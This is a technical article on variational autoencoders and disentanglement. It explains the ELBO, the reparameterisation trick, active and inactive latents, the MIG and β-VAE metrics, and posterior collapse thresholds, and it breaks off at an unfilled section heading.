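# Unsupervised discovery of human-interpretable concepts with variational autoencoders

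## How a variational autoencoder infers latent values

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a neural network with two parts. The encoder compresses each input, such as a photograph, into a short list of numbers called latents, and the decoder rebuilds the input from them. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) and *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models* (Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra, 2014) introduced the design independently.

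A VAE is trained on raw inputs without labels, and nobody specifies what any latent should stand for. Since 2016, researchers have nonetheless hoped that each latent would represent one thing that a person recognises. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2019) describes the ideal for pictures of faces as separate latents for gender, skin tone, hair colour and so forth. *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) gives practical reasons for learning such latents without labels: labelling takes human time, annotators can be inconsistent, and they may leave out properties that people find hard to identify.

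Whether latents match human-interpretable concepts depends on what the training objective rewards. The underlying theory starts with the decoder and adds the encoder as an approximation that makes the decoder usable.

### The generative model and its missing posterior

The theory treats each input x as the result of two random steps. First, a vector of latents z is drawn from a fixed distribution p(z), called the prior. Then x is drawn from a distribution p(x|z) that depends on z. The prior is usually an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each latent. The decoder computes p(x|z) from z. For a black-and-white image, it outputs the probability yᵢ that pixel i is white. If xᵢ is 1 for a white pixel and 0 for a black one, the log-probability of the image is the sum over pixels of xᵢ log yᵢ + (1 − xᵢ) log(1 − yᵢ). For real-valued data, the decoder outputs the mean of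 a Gaussian. If the variance is fixed, the log-probability is, up to constants, the negative squared error between the input and the output.

Inference runs these steps backwards: given an image, which latents probably produced it? Bayes' rule has the answer, which is the posterior distribution:

p(z|x) = p(x|z) p(z) / p(x), where p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz.

Computing the numerator takes one pass through the decoder, but the denominator, p(x), adds up the contributions of every possible z. If a model has ten latents and we try only 20 values of each, the sum has 20¹⁰ terms, which requires about ten trillion decoder passes for a single image. A linear decoder with Gaussian noise would allow a formula, but a neural network is nonlinear. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains that, because of this nonlinearity, neither p(x) nor the posterior generally has a closed form.

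Older methods could approximate the posterior by running a sampling procedure separately for each input. Kingma and Welling tried one such method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, but could not apply it efficiently to the full set. Both they and Rezende and colleagues instead trained a second network, the encoder, to output an approximate posterior q(z|x) directly.

### The evidence lower bound

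Training uses a single objective to make the decoder a good model of the data and the encoder a good approximation to the decoder's posterior. The derivation below follows *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) and uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions q and p, KL(q ‖ p) is the average of log q − log p over draws from q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q and p are the same distribution.

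Start from log p(x), the log-likelihood that the model assigns to one input. It does not depend on z, so averaging it over draws of z from the encoder's distribution changes nothing:

log p(x) = E_q[log p(x)].

Bayes' rule says that p(x) = p(x, z) / p(z|x), where p(x, z) = p(x|z) p(z) is the joint probability of input and latents. Substituting gives

log p(x) = E_q[log p(x, z) − log p(z|x)].

Now subtract log q(z|x) inside the average and add it back, grouping the terms in pairs:

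log p(x) = E_q[log p(x, z) − log q(z|x)] + E_q[log q(z|x) − log p(z|x)].

The last average is by definition KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)), the divergence between the encoder's answer and the true posterior. The other average is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Rearranged,

ELBO = log p(x) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)).

Because the divergence cannot be negative, the ELBO never exceeds the log-likelihood, and the gap between them is exactly the encoder's error, as measured by the divergence. If an image has log-likelihood −85 and the encoder's distribution diverges from the true posterior by 2, the ELBO is −87. Rezende and colleagues derived the same bound from Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of logarithms. Their derivation is shorter but does not give an expression for the gap.

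The identity also explains in what sense the encoder infers latent values. If only the encoder is adjusted, log p(x) does not change, so any improvement in the ELBO comes from moving q(z|x) towards the true posterior. Adjusting the decoder affects both terms. It can raise the likelihood of the data, or it can reshape the true posterior into one that the encoder can match more easily. In either case, the true posterior is the model's own, and nothing in the derivation ties z to the real-world causes of the photograph.

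Writing the ELBO as log p(x) minus a divergence explains what it means but gives no way to compute it, since both log p(x) and the true posterior are unknown. The same quantity written as the average E_q[log p(x, z) − log q(z|x)] contains neither of them, and random draws of z are enough to estimate it. Splitting p(x, z) into p(x|z) p(z) turns it into the form that programmers implement:

ELBO = E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

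The average on the left measures reconstruction, meaning how probable the decoder makes the original x when z is drawn from the encoder's distribution for x. The divergence on the right compares the approximate posterior with the prior. From here on, "the KL term" means this divergence averaged over inputs. The gap in the derivation is a separate quantity that involves the true posterior and is not computed during training. An ordinary VAE gives the KL term a weight of 1, while the β-VAE multiplies it by a constant β.

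### The encoder and the sampling step

For each latent, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, so the encoder of a ten-latent model outputs twenty numbers per image. Each pair defines a Gaussian, and q(z|x) is the product of these Gaussians over all latents. This treats the latents as independent given the image, which Kingma and Welling say is a simplification. The true posterior may well contain correlations that this form cannot express.

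The encoder uses the same weights for every input. Older variational methods ran a separate optimisation loop for each data point to fit its μ and σ, whereas a trained encoder computes both for a new image in a single pass. This is called amortised inference because the optimisation effort is shared across the whole dataset.

Training uses gradients, which measure how the objective would change if each weight moved a little. The reconstruction average requires a random draw of z, which interrupts the gradient calculation. If the encoder outputs μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.2, and a random-number generator returns z = 1.36, there is no way to compute how 1.36 would have changed had μ been slightly larger. An estimator that avoids this calculation already existed, but Kingma and Welling judged it impractical for their purpose because its variance was so high.

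Their solution, the reparameterisation trick, moves the randomness outside the network. Draw a noise value ε from a standard Gaussian, with no reference to the encoder, and compute

z = μ + σε.

The result has the same distribution as before. With ε = −0.7, the draw is still 1.5 + 0.2 × (−0.7) = 1.36, as in the example, but z is now an ordinary function of μ and σ. Raising μ by a small amount raises z by the same amount, and raising σ by that amount changes z by −0.7 times as much. Gradients can therefore pass from the decoder's output back through z into the encoder. Rezende and colleagues, who developed the idea at the same time, called it stochastic backpropagation.

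In each training step, the program takes a batch of inputs and runs the encoder to get μ and σ for each. It then draws one ε per latent, forms z, and runs the decoder. Finally, it computes the reconstruction score and the KL term and updates the weights of both networks together. One noise draw per input was enough in the original experiments, which used batches of 100 inputs. *Advances in Variational Inference* (2017) notes that without the noise and the KL term, the procedure reduces to a classical autoencoder. Those two additions account for everything that distinguishes a VAE's latents from an arbitrary compressed code.

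### What it costs to store information in a latent

With a Gaussian encoder and a standard Gaussian prior, the KL term needs no sampling. Under q, the average of log q is −½ ln(2π) − ½(1 + ln σ²), and the average of log p is −½ ln(2π) − ½(μ² + σ²). Subtracting gives the cost of one latent for one input:

½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1).

The total for an input is the sum over its latents, measured in nats. A nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit and equals about 1.44 bits.

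For the earlier latent, with μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.2, μ² = 2.25, σ² = 0.04 and ln σ² = −3.22, so the KL divergence from the prior is ½(2.25 + 0.04 + 3.22 − 1), or about 2.25 nats. About half of that comes from the mean's distance from zero and half from the narrowness of the distribution. A latent with μ = 0 and σ = 1 has a divergence of ½(0 + 1 − 0 − 1) = 0, because its distribution is the prior, and it would be the same for any image. Once σ is small, each further halving adds about 0.69 nats, or one bit.

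Reconstruction works against this cost. The decoder receives z with noise of size σ on it, and noise in a latent that affects the picture becomes error in the picture. Rolínek and colleagues separate the squared reconstruction error into the part that would remain if the decoder received the exact mean and the part that the noise adds. For small noise, a latent contributes approximately cσ² to the added part, where c measures how strongly the output responds to that latent (the squared length of the change in the output per unit of change in the latent). Adding the KL cost and setting the derivative to zero gives the best compromise:

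σ² = 1/(1 + 2c).

A latent with no effect on the output has c = 0, and its best σ is 1, the prior's value. A latent with c = 12 has a best σ² of 1/25, so σ = 0.2, as in the example. The calculation holds the decoder fixed and treats it as locally linear, so it only roughly describes training, but it gets the direction of the two pressures right. Similar reasoning applies to the means. To make two images distinguishable, the encoder must either put their means far apart relative to σ or make σ smaller, and both increase the KL term.

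A latent therefore stays in use only when it improves the reconstruction log-likelihood by more than its KL penalty. If the latent's values over the whole dataset have the prior's mean and variance, so that μ² + σ² averages 1, the penalty averages −ln σ. With σ = 0.2, that is 1.61 nats per image. If switching the latent off and adjusting the decoder to do without it would lower the reconstruction log-likelihood by only 1 nat per image, the ELBO would be higher with the latent off.

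### Active and inactive latents

This trade-off sharply divides the latents into active and inactive ones. An active latent carries information about the input. In a trained VAE, its σ is typically far below 1 and its mean μ varies from image to image. An inactive latent stays at the prior, with μ near 0 and σ near 1, and the decoder does not use it. Rolínek and colleagues observe that VAEs trained on several datasets settle into this pattern very early in training.

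A trained VAE may leave many of its latents unused. In *Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (2015), Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov trained VAEs with 50 latents and counted a latent as active if the variance of its mean across inputs was above 0.01. Only 19 latents were active on MNIST, and 28 were active on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets. The exact threshold mattered little because the measured variances fell into two widely separated groups. Removing the inactive latents from the trained models changed the log-likelihood of test images by less than 0.06 nats.

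The same team tested whether inactive latents result from a failure of optimisation, with some latents never getting started, by switching objectives partway through training. Their variant of the VAE averages over several draws of z to obtain a tighter bound, and it tended to keep more latents active. A model trained that way had 25 active latents on MNIST. After further training on the ordinary VAE objective, it had 23 and fit the test data less well. In the reverse experiment, an ordinary VAE went from 19 active latents to 22. The VAE objective thus switched off latents that had been working, which is good evidence that the objective itself is mainly responsible for inactive latents.

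Optimisation still plays some part. At the start of training the decoder is poor and gains little from z, so the easiest improvement is to set every latent to the prior. Kingma and Welling report in their 2019 introduction that training can get stuck there. One remedy is to raise the weight of the KL term slowly from 0 to 1. Another, called free bits, removes the incentive to store less than some minimum amount of information in each latent or group of latents. Researchers use the term posterior collapse when latents that the model ought to have used become inactive. If the data vary in only five ways, however, five active latents out of ten may be the right number. A VAE with 19 active latents has at most 19 candidates for a one-to-one match with concepts.

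### Why the mean serves as the inferred value

The encoder returns a distribution for each latent, but a statement such as "this face scores 1.5 on latent 3" requires a single number. The usual choice is the mean, μ, which is also the most probable value of a Gaussian and is the same every time the encoder runs on the same image. A sampled z adds noise that is independent of the image and so provides no information about it. For an active latent with a small σ, the sampled z is close to μ.

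Using the mean instead of a sample makes little difference in some uses. *Improving VAE-based Representation Learning* (2022) trained classifiers to predict labels from a sample, from the mean alone, or from the mean and standard deviation together. Across four kinds of VAE, the results differed by at most 1.5%. The choice can matter more when studying how latents relate to one another. *Be More Active!* (Bonheme and Grzes, 2024) starts from the finding that the means are more correlated with each other than the sampled values are. Inactive latents show how this can happen. Their means stay so close to zero that the objective barely penalizes any pattern in the tiny deviations, while noise with a standard deviation of 1 hides that pattern in the sampled values. Researchers who check that the samples are independent and then use the means may therefore be relying on independence that the means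 lack.

### Factors, independent components and concepts

An active latent must represent something. It could match several things, and researchers do not always distinguish between them.

A factor is a property that someone varied when making the data. For example, dSprites, a dataset of drawn shapes, has 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 rotations and 32 positions along each axis, which makes 737,280 combinations. Since its makers recorded each setting, an experimenter can compare any latent with the recorded factors. A code is disentangled when each factor changes one latent and leaves the others nearly unchanged.

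A statistically independent component is a quantity whose value gives no information about the other components. The factors in datasets like dSprites are independent because the makers combined them freely, but in most real data factors are correlated. For example, tall people tend to weigh more. Kim and Mnih concede that the usual definition of disentanglement allows neither correlations nor hierarchies among factors, and that it suits synthetic data better than most realistic data. Searching for independent components does not favor separating properties that vary together. Träuble and colleagues, in *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020), trained models on images in which two factors, such as an object's size and the viewing angle, were correlated, and found that the two remained entangled in the latents.

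Independence also doesn't guarantee that each latent represents a single concept. If a and b are independent standard Gaussians, then so are (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, but each of these mixes a and b. Rolínek and colleagues show that such rotations of the latents don't change the idealised VAE objective. Latents that are all inactive are also independent, but they carry no information about the input, which is why Kim and Mnih call independence necessary but not sufficient.

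A concept is a property that a person can recognise and name. It may coincide with a factor, as size does in dSprites, but it doesn't have to. Rotating a drawn square by 90 degrees changes the recorded rotation but not the picture, so neither a person nor an encoder could read that factor from the image. In photographs, a concept usually has no matching factor. A person can see that someone looks tired, but no one set a value for tiredness when taking the picture. Strong results on factors are therefore indirect evidence about concepts, and the strength of that evidence depends on how closely the chosen factors match the distinctions people draw.

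### Latent traversals

The most common way to find out what a latent does is a latent traversal. The experimenter encodes an image, holds all latents but one at their means, and varies the remaining latent over a range, say from −2 to 2, which covers about 95% of the prior. The decoder turns each setting into an image, producing a row of images. Rolínek and colleagues reproduce a typical example from a β-VAE trained on photographs of celebrities, in which a face turns from one side to the other and little else changes. Traversals are still used, and *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025) includes a set with one row in which only the angle changes and another in which several attributes change at once.

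A good traversal is more persuasive than it should be. It starts from one image, and a latent that only turns the head of one person may also change the hair of another. Training from a different random start may also produce an entirely different set of latents. Kim and Mnih point out that comparing methods reliably would require inspecting many traversals over many images, random seeds and stages of training, and that human judgement of them is slow and subjective. Researchers can also choose which traversals to show. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) shows one-sided sweeps for celebrity faces because some attributes appear in only one direction of a latent, and for comparison it shows the most similar latents of a rival model. The paper discloses both choices, which are reasonable for an illustration, but readers of such a figure see only the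 best latents and can't tell how the rest behave.

A less obvious weakness is that a traversal tests the decoder. It shows how the picture changes when someone sets a latent by hand, but gives little evidence of whether the encoder would assign that value to a real image with the same property. Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) found in *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* that an ordinarily trained VAE does not reliably encode the typical samples that its own decoder generates. Changing a latent could therefore produce a clean sequence of turning heads even if the value the encoder assigns to it is an unreliable measure of head angle in photographs.

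Traversals are better at exposing failure. In *Beta-VAE Reproducibility* (2021), they revealed a fault in an early numerical score of disentanglement. Three models of drawn shapes scored almost perfectly, but their traversals suggested that generally only two of the five latents had been learnt well, and that even those might be entangled.

### The mutual information gap

When the factors are known, a metric can replace visual inspection. One of the most widely used is the mutual information gap (MIG) of Chen and colleagues, which uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy of a factor, H(v), is the uncertainty about its value before the latents are observed. The mutual information between a latent and the factor, I(z; v), is how much knowing the latent reduces that uncertainty. It is zero when the two are independent, and it cannot exceed H(v) when the factor takes discrete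 values.

To compute MIG, take one factor, find its mutual information with every latent, subtract the second-highest value from the highest, and divide by the factor's entropy. Then average over the factors. Suppose a dataset has three equally likely shapes. The entropy of shape is ln 3, or 1.10 nats. If the most informative latent supplies 0.8 nats about shape and the runner-up supplies 0.2, the gap for shape is (0.8 − 0.2)/1.10 = 0.55. Had the runner-up also supplied 0.8, the gap would have been 0, however well the two latents together identified the shape. (The example is only an illustration: in their own tests on dSprites, Chen and colleagues score size, rotation and the two positions, and treat shape as noise.)

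The measure is demanding because it subtracts the value for the second most informative latent. If two latents each blend horizontal and vertical position, both are informative about both factors, and the gap closes. It also closes when one latent duplicates another. Dividing by entropy puts factors with 3 values and factors with 40 on the same scale, so the final score always lies between 0 and 1.

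The mutual information gap (MIG) checks whether each factor is captured by a single latent, but not whether each latent captures only one factor. In *FAVAE* (2019), which applies VAEs to sequences, a heavy KL weight on simple data pushed information about all the factors into one latent. MIG was high because no second latent held information about any of them, and the researchers had to exclude such cases by hand. Träuble and colleagues found a different problem with their correlated data, where MIG showed no clear trend as the correlation grew. Even when they scored just the two correlated factors, only DCI, another measure based on predicting factors from latents, tracked the entanglement they had observed.

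Published values of the mutual information gap (MIG) also depend on whether the score is computed from the encoder's full distribution, including its noise, or only from the means. The original definition uses the full distribution. Locatello and colleagues, in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), use the means, sorting each latent into 20 bins over 10,000 data points. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) reports both versions, and including the noise lowers the score. A MIG of 0.4 in one paper and 0.5 in another may therefore describe equally good models.

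The larger restriction is that MIG needs the recorded value of every factor it scores. These values are available for drawn shapes and rendered faces, but for few of the datasets where an unsupervised method would be useful. Kim and Mnih wrote in 2018 that, without such values, inspecting traversals was the only viable way to assess disentanglement.

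## The β-VAE and the weight on the KL term

The first strong evidence that single latents can match factors came from raising β, the weight on the KL term, above its ordinary value of 1. The β-VAE's objective is

objective = E_q[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

Storing another nat in the latents then raises the objective only if it improves the reconstruction log-likelihood by more than β nats. For β above 1, the objective is still a lower bound on log p(x), but a looser one than the ELBO. A β-VAE therefore gives up some accuracy as a model of the data to store fewer nats in the latents.

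The idea came from Higgins, Matthey and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Their 2016 paper, *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, draws an analogy with the visual system of infants, which according to one theory learns by removing redundancy from a stream of smoothly changing images. They expected a network under similar pressure to find the independent properties behind its images.

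### Position, size and rotation in drawn shapes

Their main test used dSprites, a dataset of 64×64-pixel images of white hearts, ovals and squares on a black background. They trained a VAE with ten latents and β = 4. Of the five latents that became active, one followed horizontal position, one vertical position and one size. The other two shared rotation, behaving roughly like the cosine and sine of an angle. The five inactive latents stayed at the prior. They noted that nothing guarantees such alignment with human intuition, though they found it very common.

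The latents only partly matched the recorded factors. No latent was dedicated to shape, although shape may be the first thing a person would mention. The rotation latents completed a cycle every 360 degrees for a heart, 180 for an oval and 90 for a square. They therefore tracked how the picture looked, so anyone reading an angle from them would first need to know the shape.

Another experiment in the 2016 paper shows that independent components can differ from the parts a person would name. The images showed an "amoeba" with two pairs of arms, and the arms in each pair always changed length together. With β = 16.38, the VAE used one latent for each pair, plus a third that switched between two halves of one pair's range, and none for individual arms. This code is efficient for these images, but a person would probably describe the amoeba as having four arms.

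The results also depended on how finely the images sampled each factor. When Higgins and colleagues removed images of the drawn shapes so that neighbouring positions, sizes or angles were further apart, disentanglement declined. Training still worked well on about 55% of the images when they kept the fine steps and left out some combinations of factors instead. Few collections of photographs show their subject varying in such small, even steps.

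### Chairs and faces

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) named the method in *β-VAE* and compared it with an ordinary VAE on more detailed pictures. They used 32 latents and set the weight β to 5 for rendered chairs, 20 for rendered faces and 250 for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs.

On the chair images, the β-VAE used separate latents for viewing angle, width and leg style, whereas the ordinary VAE mixed width with leg style. The β-VAE could also generate an armchair with the round base of an office chair, a combination absent from the training images. The two models differed less on the rendered faces. There the ordinary VAE also separated lighting from vertical viewing angle, and its main problem was rotating the head smoothly from side to side.

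The β-VAE came closest to the original hope on the celebrity photographs, where it had latents for head angle, emotion, hairstyle, skin colour and image saturation. In the ordinary VAE, the latent that turned the head also changed emotion and gender. But one β-VAE latent changed an elderly man into a younger woman, which most people would describe as two changes. This would be expected if the older celebrities in the collection are more often men. The β-VAE also failed to isolate sunglasses cleanly, while InfoGAN, a rival method that also uses no labels, sometimes succeeded. All these findings come from traversals, which test the decoder more than the encoder.

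### The β-VAE score

For the drawn shapes, the 2017 paper introduced a numerical score. It works as follows:

1. Pick one of the four factors (size, rotation or either position) at random.
2. Make two images that agree on that factor and have random values for everything else.
3. Encode both images and take the absolute difference between their means, latent by latent.
4. Average these differences over many such pairs.
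5. Train a linear classifier to tell from the averages which factor the pairs shared.

The score is the classifier's accuracy on new examples. If one latent encodes only size, its average difference is close to zero whenever the pairs share a size, which a linear classifier can easily detect. In the 2016 version, the two images instead differed in a single factor, and the classifier predicted which one.

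With four factors, guessing would score 25%. Higgins and colleagues reported these results:

| Code | Score |
|---|---|
| DC-IGN, a method that uses some label information | 99.3% |
| β-VAE with β = 4 | 99.2% |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 84.9% |
| InfoGAN | 73.5% |
| Ordinary VAE | 61.6% |
| Raw pixels | 45.8% |
| Untrained VAE | 44.1% |

The gap between 61.6% and 99.2% is large, and those two models differ only in β, but the score is a weaker guide to whether the latents are interpretable. PCA, a classical method that finds the directions along which data vary most, scored well above the ordinary VAE, even though PCA components generally do not align with the factors, according to the same paper. A linear classifier can add up evidence from several latents, so splitting rotation between two of them does not lower this score, though it would lower the MIG. Kim and Mnih also noted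 that a code that captures only three of four factors can still score 100%, because the classifier can identify the fourth by elimination.

The team trained ten copies of each model, scored each copy three times and discarded the lower half of the thirty scores to remove a few training runs that had diverged. The reported figures therefore favour the better runs and hide much of the variation between random starts.

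In a separate test in the same paper, a linear classifier predicted the value of each factor. Its accuracy, averaged over five factors including shape, was 43.0% with the β-VAE, 41.3% with PCA and 21.8% with the ordinary VAE. On shape alone, accuracy with the β-VAE was 50.1%, compared with 33% for guessing among the three shapes. This is consistent with the traversals, in which shape had no latent of its own.

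Someone also has to choose β. Disentanglement first rose and then fell as β increased, and models with more latents needed a higher β. Higgins and colleagues suggest choosing β with the disentanglement score, if labels exist for at least some images, or by looking at traversals. On the drawn shapes, both methods gave similar answers. Both also bring some human knowledge of the factors into a procedure that otherwise uses no labels. Reconstruction quality, the usual measure of a VAE's performance, can't replace that knowledge, because the sharpest reconstructions often came from entangled codes.

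### Latents as noisy channels

The 2017 paper attributed the effect of β partly to the limit on information and partly to the independence built into the prior. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) expanded on the role of the information limit in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*. They treat each latent as a noisy channel in which the encoder sends the mean μ, noise of size σ disturbs it, and the decoder receives z. A latent's average KL divergence from the prior is an upper limit on the information that gets through, and raising that limit increases the loss in proportion to β.

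When capacity is limited, the approximate posteriors of different images overlap, so the decoder sometimes receives a value of z that is more typical of another image. This adds little reconstruction error if the two images look similar, so training favors placing similar images close together in the latent space. Burgess and colleagues illustrated this with pictures of a single blurred dot that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. With β = 150, the model used two latents, and small steps in either moved the dot slightly. An ordinary VAE spread the same two factors over four latents, and in places a small step made the dot jump or produced two dots.

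A tight limit on capacity also determines which properties enter the code first. In dSprites, position comes first, because drawing a heart even a few pixels from where it belongs makes many pixels wrong and sharply lowers the log-likelihood. As the capacity grows, more precision about position improves the log-likelihood less and less, until storing size improves it more.

To test this, the team built a simplified model that received the recorded factors directly, scaled each one, added noise to it and decoded the result into an image. During training, they gradually raised the permitted total KL from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below 5 nats, the model stored information only about horizontal and vertical position, in equal amounts. It began to store information about size at around 6 nats. The reconstructions had the right size at 7.3 nats, the right shape at 15.4 and the right rotation at 23.8.

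Because this model received the factors already separated, the experiment is evidence about which information is worth storing at each level of capacity, but not about why a VAE would put each factor in its own latent. Burgess and colleagues hypothesise that factors needing different precision end up in different latents because the encoder sets a separate noise level for each latent.

This account also suggests that a β-VAE is likely to miss concepts that change few pixels, even though people may care about them, because the order depends on how much each property changes the pixels. A shift in someone's gaze, for example, alters few pixels, while a change in lighting alters nearly all of them. Higgins and colleagues had already observed that raising β can lose factors that change the pixels only slightly.

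### Raising the capacity gradually

If a low capacity separates the most important factors and a high one gives good pictures, it makes sense to start low and increase it. Burgess and colleagues replaced the fixed weight β with a target C for the KL term:

objective = E_q[log p(x|z)] − γ |KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − C|.

Setting γ = 1000 penalizes any departure from the target C so heavily that the KL term stays close to it. C rose steadily from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps for dSprites, and went up to 50 nats for the celebrity photographs.

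On a coloured version of dSprites, the resulting model had separate latents for vertical position, horizontal position, size, shape and rotation, and three more for colour. The other two of its ten latents were inactive. The model with β = 4 had lacked a latent for shape. The new model's reconstructions were hard to tell from the originals. On the chairs, each latent changed one or a few recognisable features, such as the viewing angle, the size or the style of the legs and back. Burgess and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what the right set of latents for chairs would be. They support the schedule only with traversals, not with a score over many random starts.

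### The threshold at which a latent switches off

For a linear encoder and decoder, we can calculate exactly when a latent becomes inactive. PCA gives directions along which the data are uncorrelated. We consider one of these directions, along which the data have variance v. We assume that the decoder's Gaussian noise has a fixed variance s², and that one latent encodes the data's coordinate in this direction.

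The latent's values vary across the dataset both because the inputs differ and because the encoder adds noise. Rescaling both parts together doesn't change what the decoder can recover, and the KL term is smallest when the total variance is 1, as in the prior. Noise then makes up a fraction σ² of the variance, and the KL term averages −½ ln σ² nats, which equals the −ln σ found earlier.

The best linear decoder recovers the coordinate with an average squared error of vσ². If σ² = 1, the latent is pure noise, and the error is the whole variance v. If σ² is close to 0, the error almost vanishes. Dividing the squared error by 2s² turns it into a loss of log-likelihood, so the cost of this direction is

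vσ²/(2s²) − (β/2) ln σ².

Setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero gives v/(2s²) = β/(2σ²), and therefore

σ² = βs²/v.

A share of the variance can't exceed 1. If v is smaller than βs², the loss keeps falling until σ² reaches 1, where the latent is inactive. A direction therefore keeps an active latent only if v > βs².

With s² = 0.1, the threshold is 0.1 at β = 1 and 0.4 at β = 4. Two directions with variances 1.0 and 0.3 then behave as follows:

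| Variance v | β | Noise share σ² | Average KL cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.15 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 1 (inactive) | 0 |

The model encodes both directions at β = 1 but only the stronger one at β = 4. For the stronger direction, the share of variance that the decoder fails to recover rises from 10% to 40%, and this loss appears as blur in images.

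Wang and Ziyin (2022), in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, prove the same threshold for linear models with any number of latents and show that it does not depend on the variance of the prior. They think losing some latents may help, since the weakest directions often contain mostly noise, but losing all of them is always a failure.

β and s² enter the threshold only as the product βs², so a value of β means little unless we also know the decoder's noise. This helps to explain why published weights differ so much. The 2016 paper reported a latent for chair rotation at β = 1, but the 2017 paper needed β = 5 for the chairs and found that the ordinary VAE, with β = 1, entangled their factors. The earlier model had ten latents and a Gaussian decoder, while the later one had 32 latents and a decoder that output pixel probabilities, so β = 1 did not exert the same pressure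 in both.

The linear threshold also predicts much of the behavior of nonlinear networks. Wang and Ziyin trained a nonlinear VAE with five latents on MNIST, with the decoder's noise variance fixed at 1. The theory predicts that the latents will collapse one by one at β = 2.57, 2.84, 3.25, 3.74 and 5.12. The generated digits became blurrier and less varied as β passed these values, and the model collapsed completely at around β = 5.

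Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, extended the condition for total collapse to nonlinear encoders and decoders. They showed that the collapsed solution becomes stable once βs² exceeds the largest variance along any direction. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the predicted threshold was β = 22.15, and a convolutional β-VAE collapsed close to it. The analysis covers only small changes around the collapsed solution, so a nonlinear network could in principle have a better solution further away. The experiment gave no sign of one, but it used images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, which removes much of the structure that a nonlinear decoder could exploit.

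### Collapse in an ordinary VAE

At β = 1, the threshold is s², so the calculation also offers an explanation for inactive latents in ordinary VAEs. In *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) asked whether the KL term is responsible. They compared the linear VAE with probabilistic PCA, which has the same linear decoder but needs neither an encoder nor a KL term because its log-likelihood has an exact formula. Directions with variance below s² collapse in probabilistic PCA too. They also proved that the linear VAE's ELBO adds no local optima to those of the exact likelihood. A linear decoder that assumes too much noise therefore treats real variation as noise, even with perfect inference.

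They then trained nonlinear VAEs with 200 latents on MNIST, counting a latent as collapsed if its KL divergence was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of the images. About 90% of the latents collapsed with the noise variance fixed at 10, 27% at 1, 3% at 0.1, and none at 0.01. Of these settings, a variance of 1 gave by far the best ELBO, even though more latents were active at the lower variances.

Letting the network learn its noise variance helped less than the linear theory suggests. From five starting values between 0.001 and 10, the variance always ended between 1.18 and 1.32, yet the share of collapsed latents ranged from 23% to 74%. The final variances were too similar for the threshold to explain that spread. Lucas and colleagues suggest that nonlinear networks get stuck in local optima. Even the number of latents that might represent concepts can therefore depend on how training began.

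### The fall in scores at high β

The rise and fall that the DeepMind team saw on drawn shapes also appears on harder data. Vu, Wan and Wei (2026), in *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs*, trained models with 15 latents at eight values of β from 1 to 256, with ten random starts. They used dSprites, Shapes3D (rendered objects in coloured rooms) and MPI3D-real (photographs of a robot arm holding objects). On all three datasets, both MIG and SAP peaked at middling values of β and fell at high ones. SAP is a score based on how well single latents predict each factor. The decline in both scores was most pronounced on the photographs.

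These scores fall because, when every latent is inactive, the best and second-best latents are equally uninformative about each factor, so the gap between them is zero.

Vu and colleagues also prove that any β greater than 1 leads to total collapse in linear models, a much stricter limit than the threshold above. In simulations with 100 observed variables, ten latents and five factors, the scores dropped towards zero once β passed 1, under each of two optimisation methods.

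The two results differ because of the decoder's noise. The threshold calculation held s² fixed, but the decoder of Vu and colleagues learns a full noise covariance, so it can fit a separate noise variance to each direction. The cost of a direction then includes another term, ½ ln s², which comes from the normalising constant of the Gaussian and did not matter while s² was fixed. Substituting the best noise share, σ² = βs²/v, gives

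cost = ((1 − β)/2) ln s² + terms that do not depend on s².

For β above 1, this loss falls as s² grows. Training therefore increases the decoder's noise until βs² reaches v and the latent switches off. The noise then keeps growing until s² = v, where it reproduces the variance of the data by itself. For a direction with v = 1 and β = 4, the loss is 2.68 nats with an active latent and s² = 0.1, but 0.50 with no latent and s² = 1 (omitting a shared constant). At β = 1, the loss is 0.50 for both solutions.

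The linear model can ignore its latents because its data are Gaussian, so Gaussian noise with the right covariance describes them perfectly. Gaussian noise around an average image cannot reproduce pictures of hearts and squares. The image models in the same paper also lack a free noise covariance, because their decoders output a separate probability for each pixel. Their scores declined gradually instead of collapsing just above β = 1. The threshold with fixed noise is therefore a better guide for β-VAEs trained on images than the theorem, which describes an extreme case.

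A decoder can also learn a single noise variance that all directions share. Wang and Ziyin find that an ordinary VAE with such a decoder can still collapse completely on some datasets, and that a β below 1 prevents this.

### An extra penalty on reconstruction error

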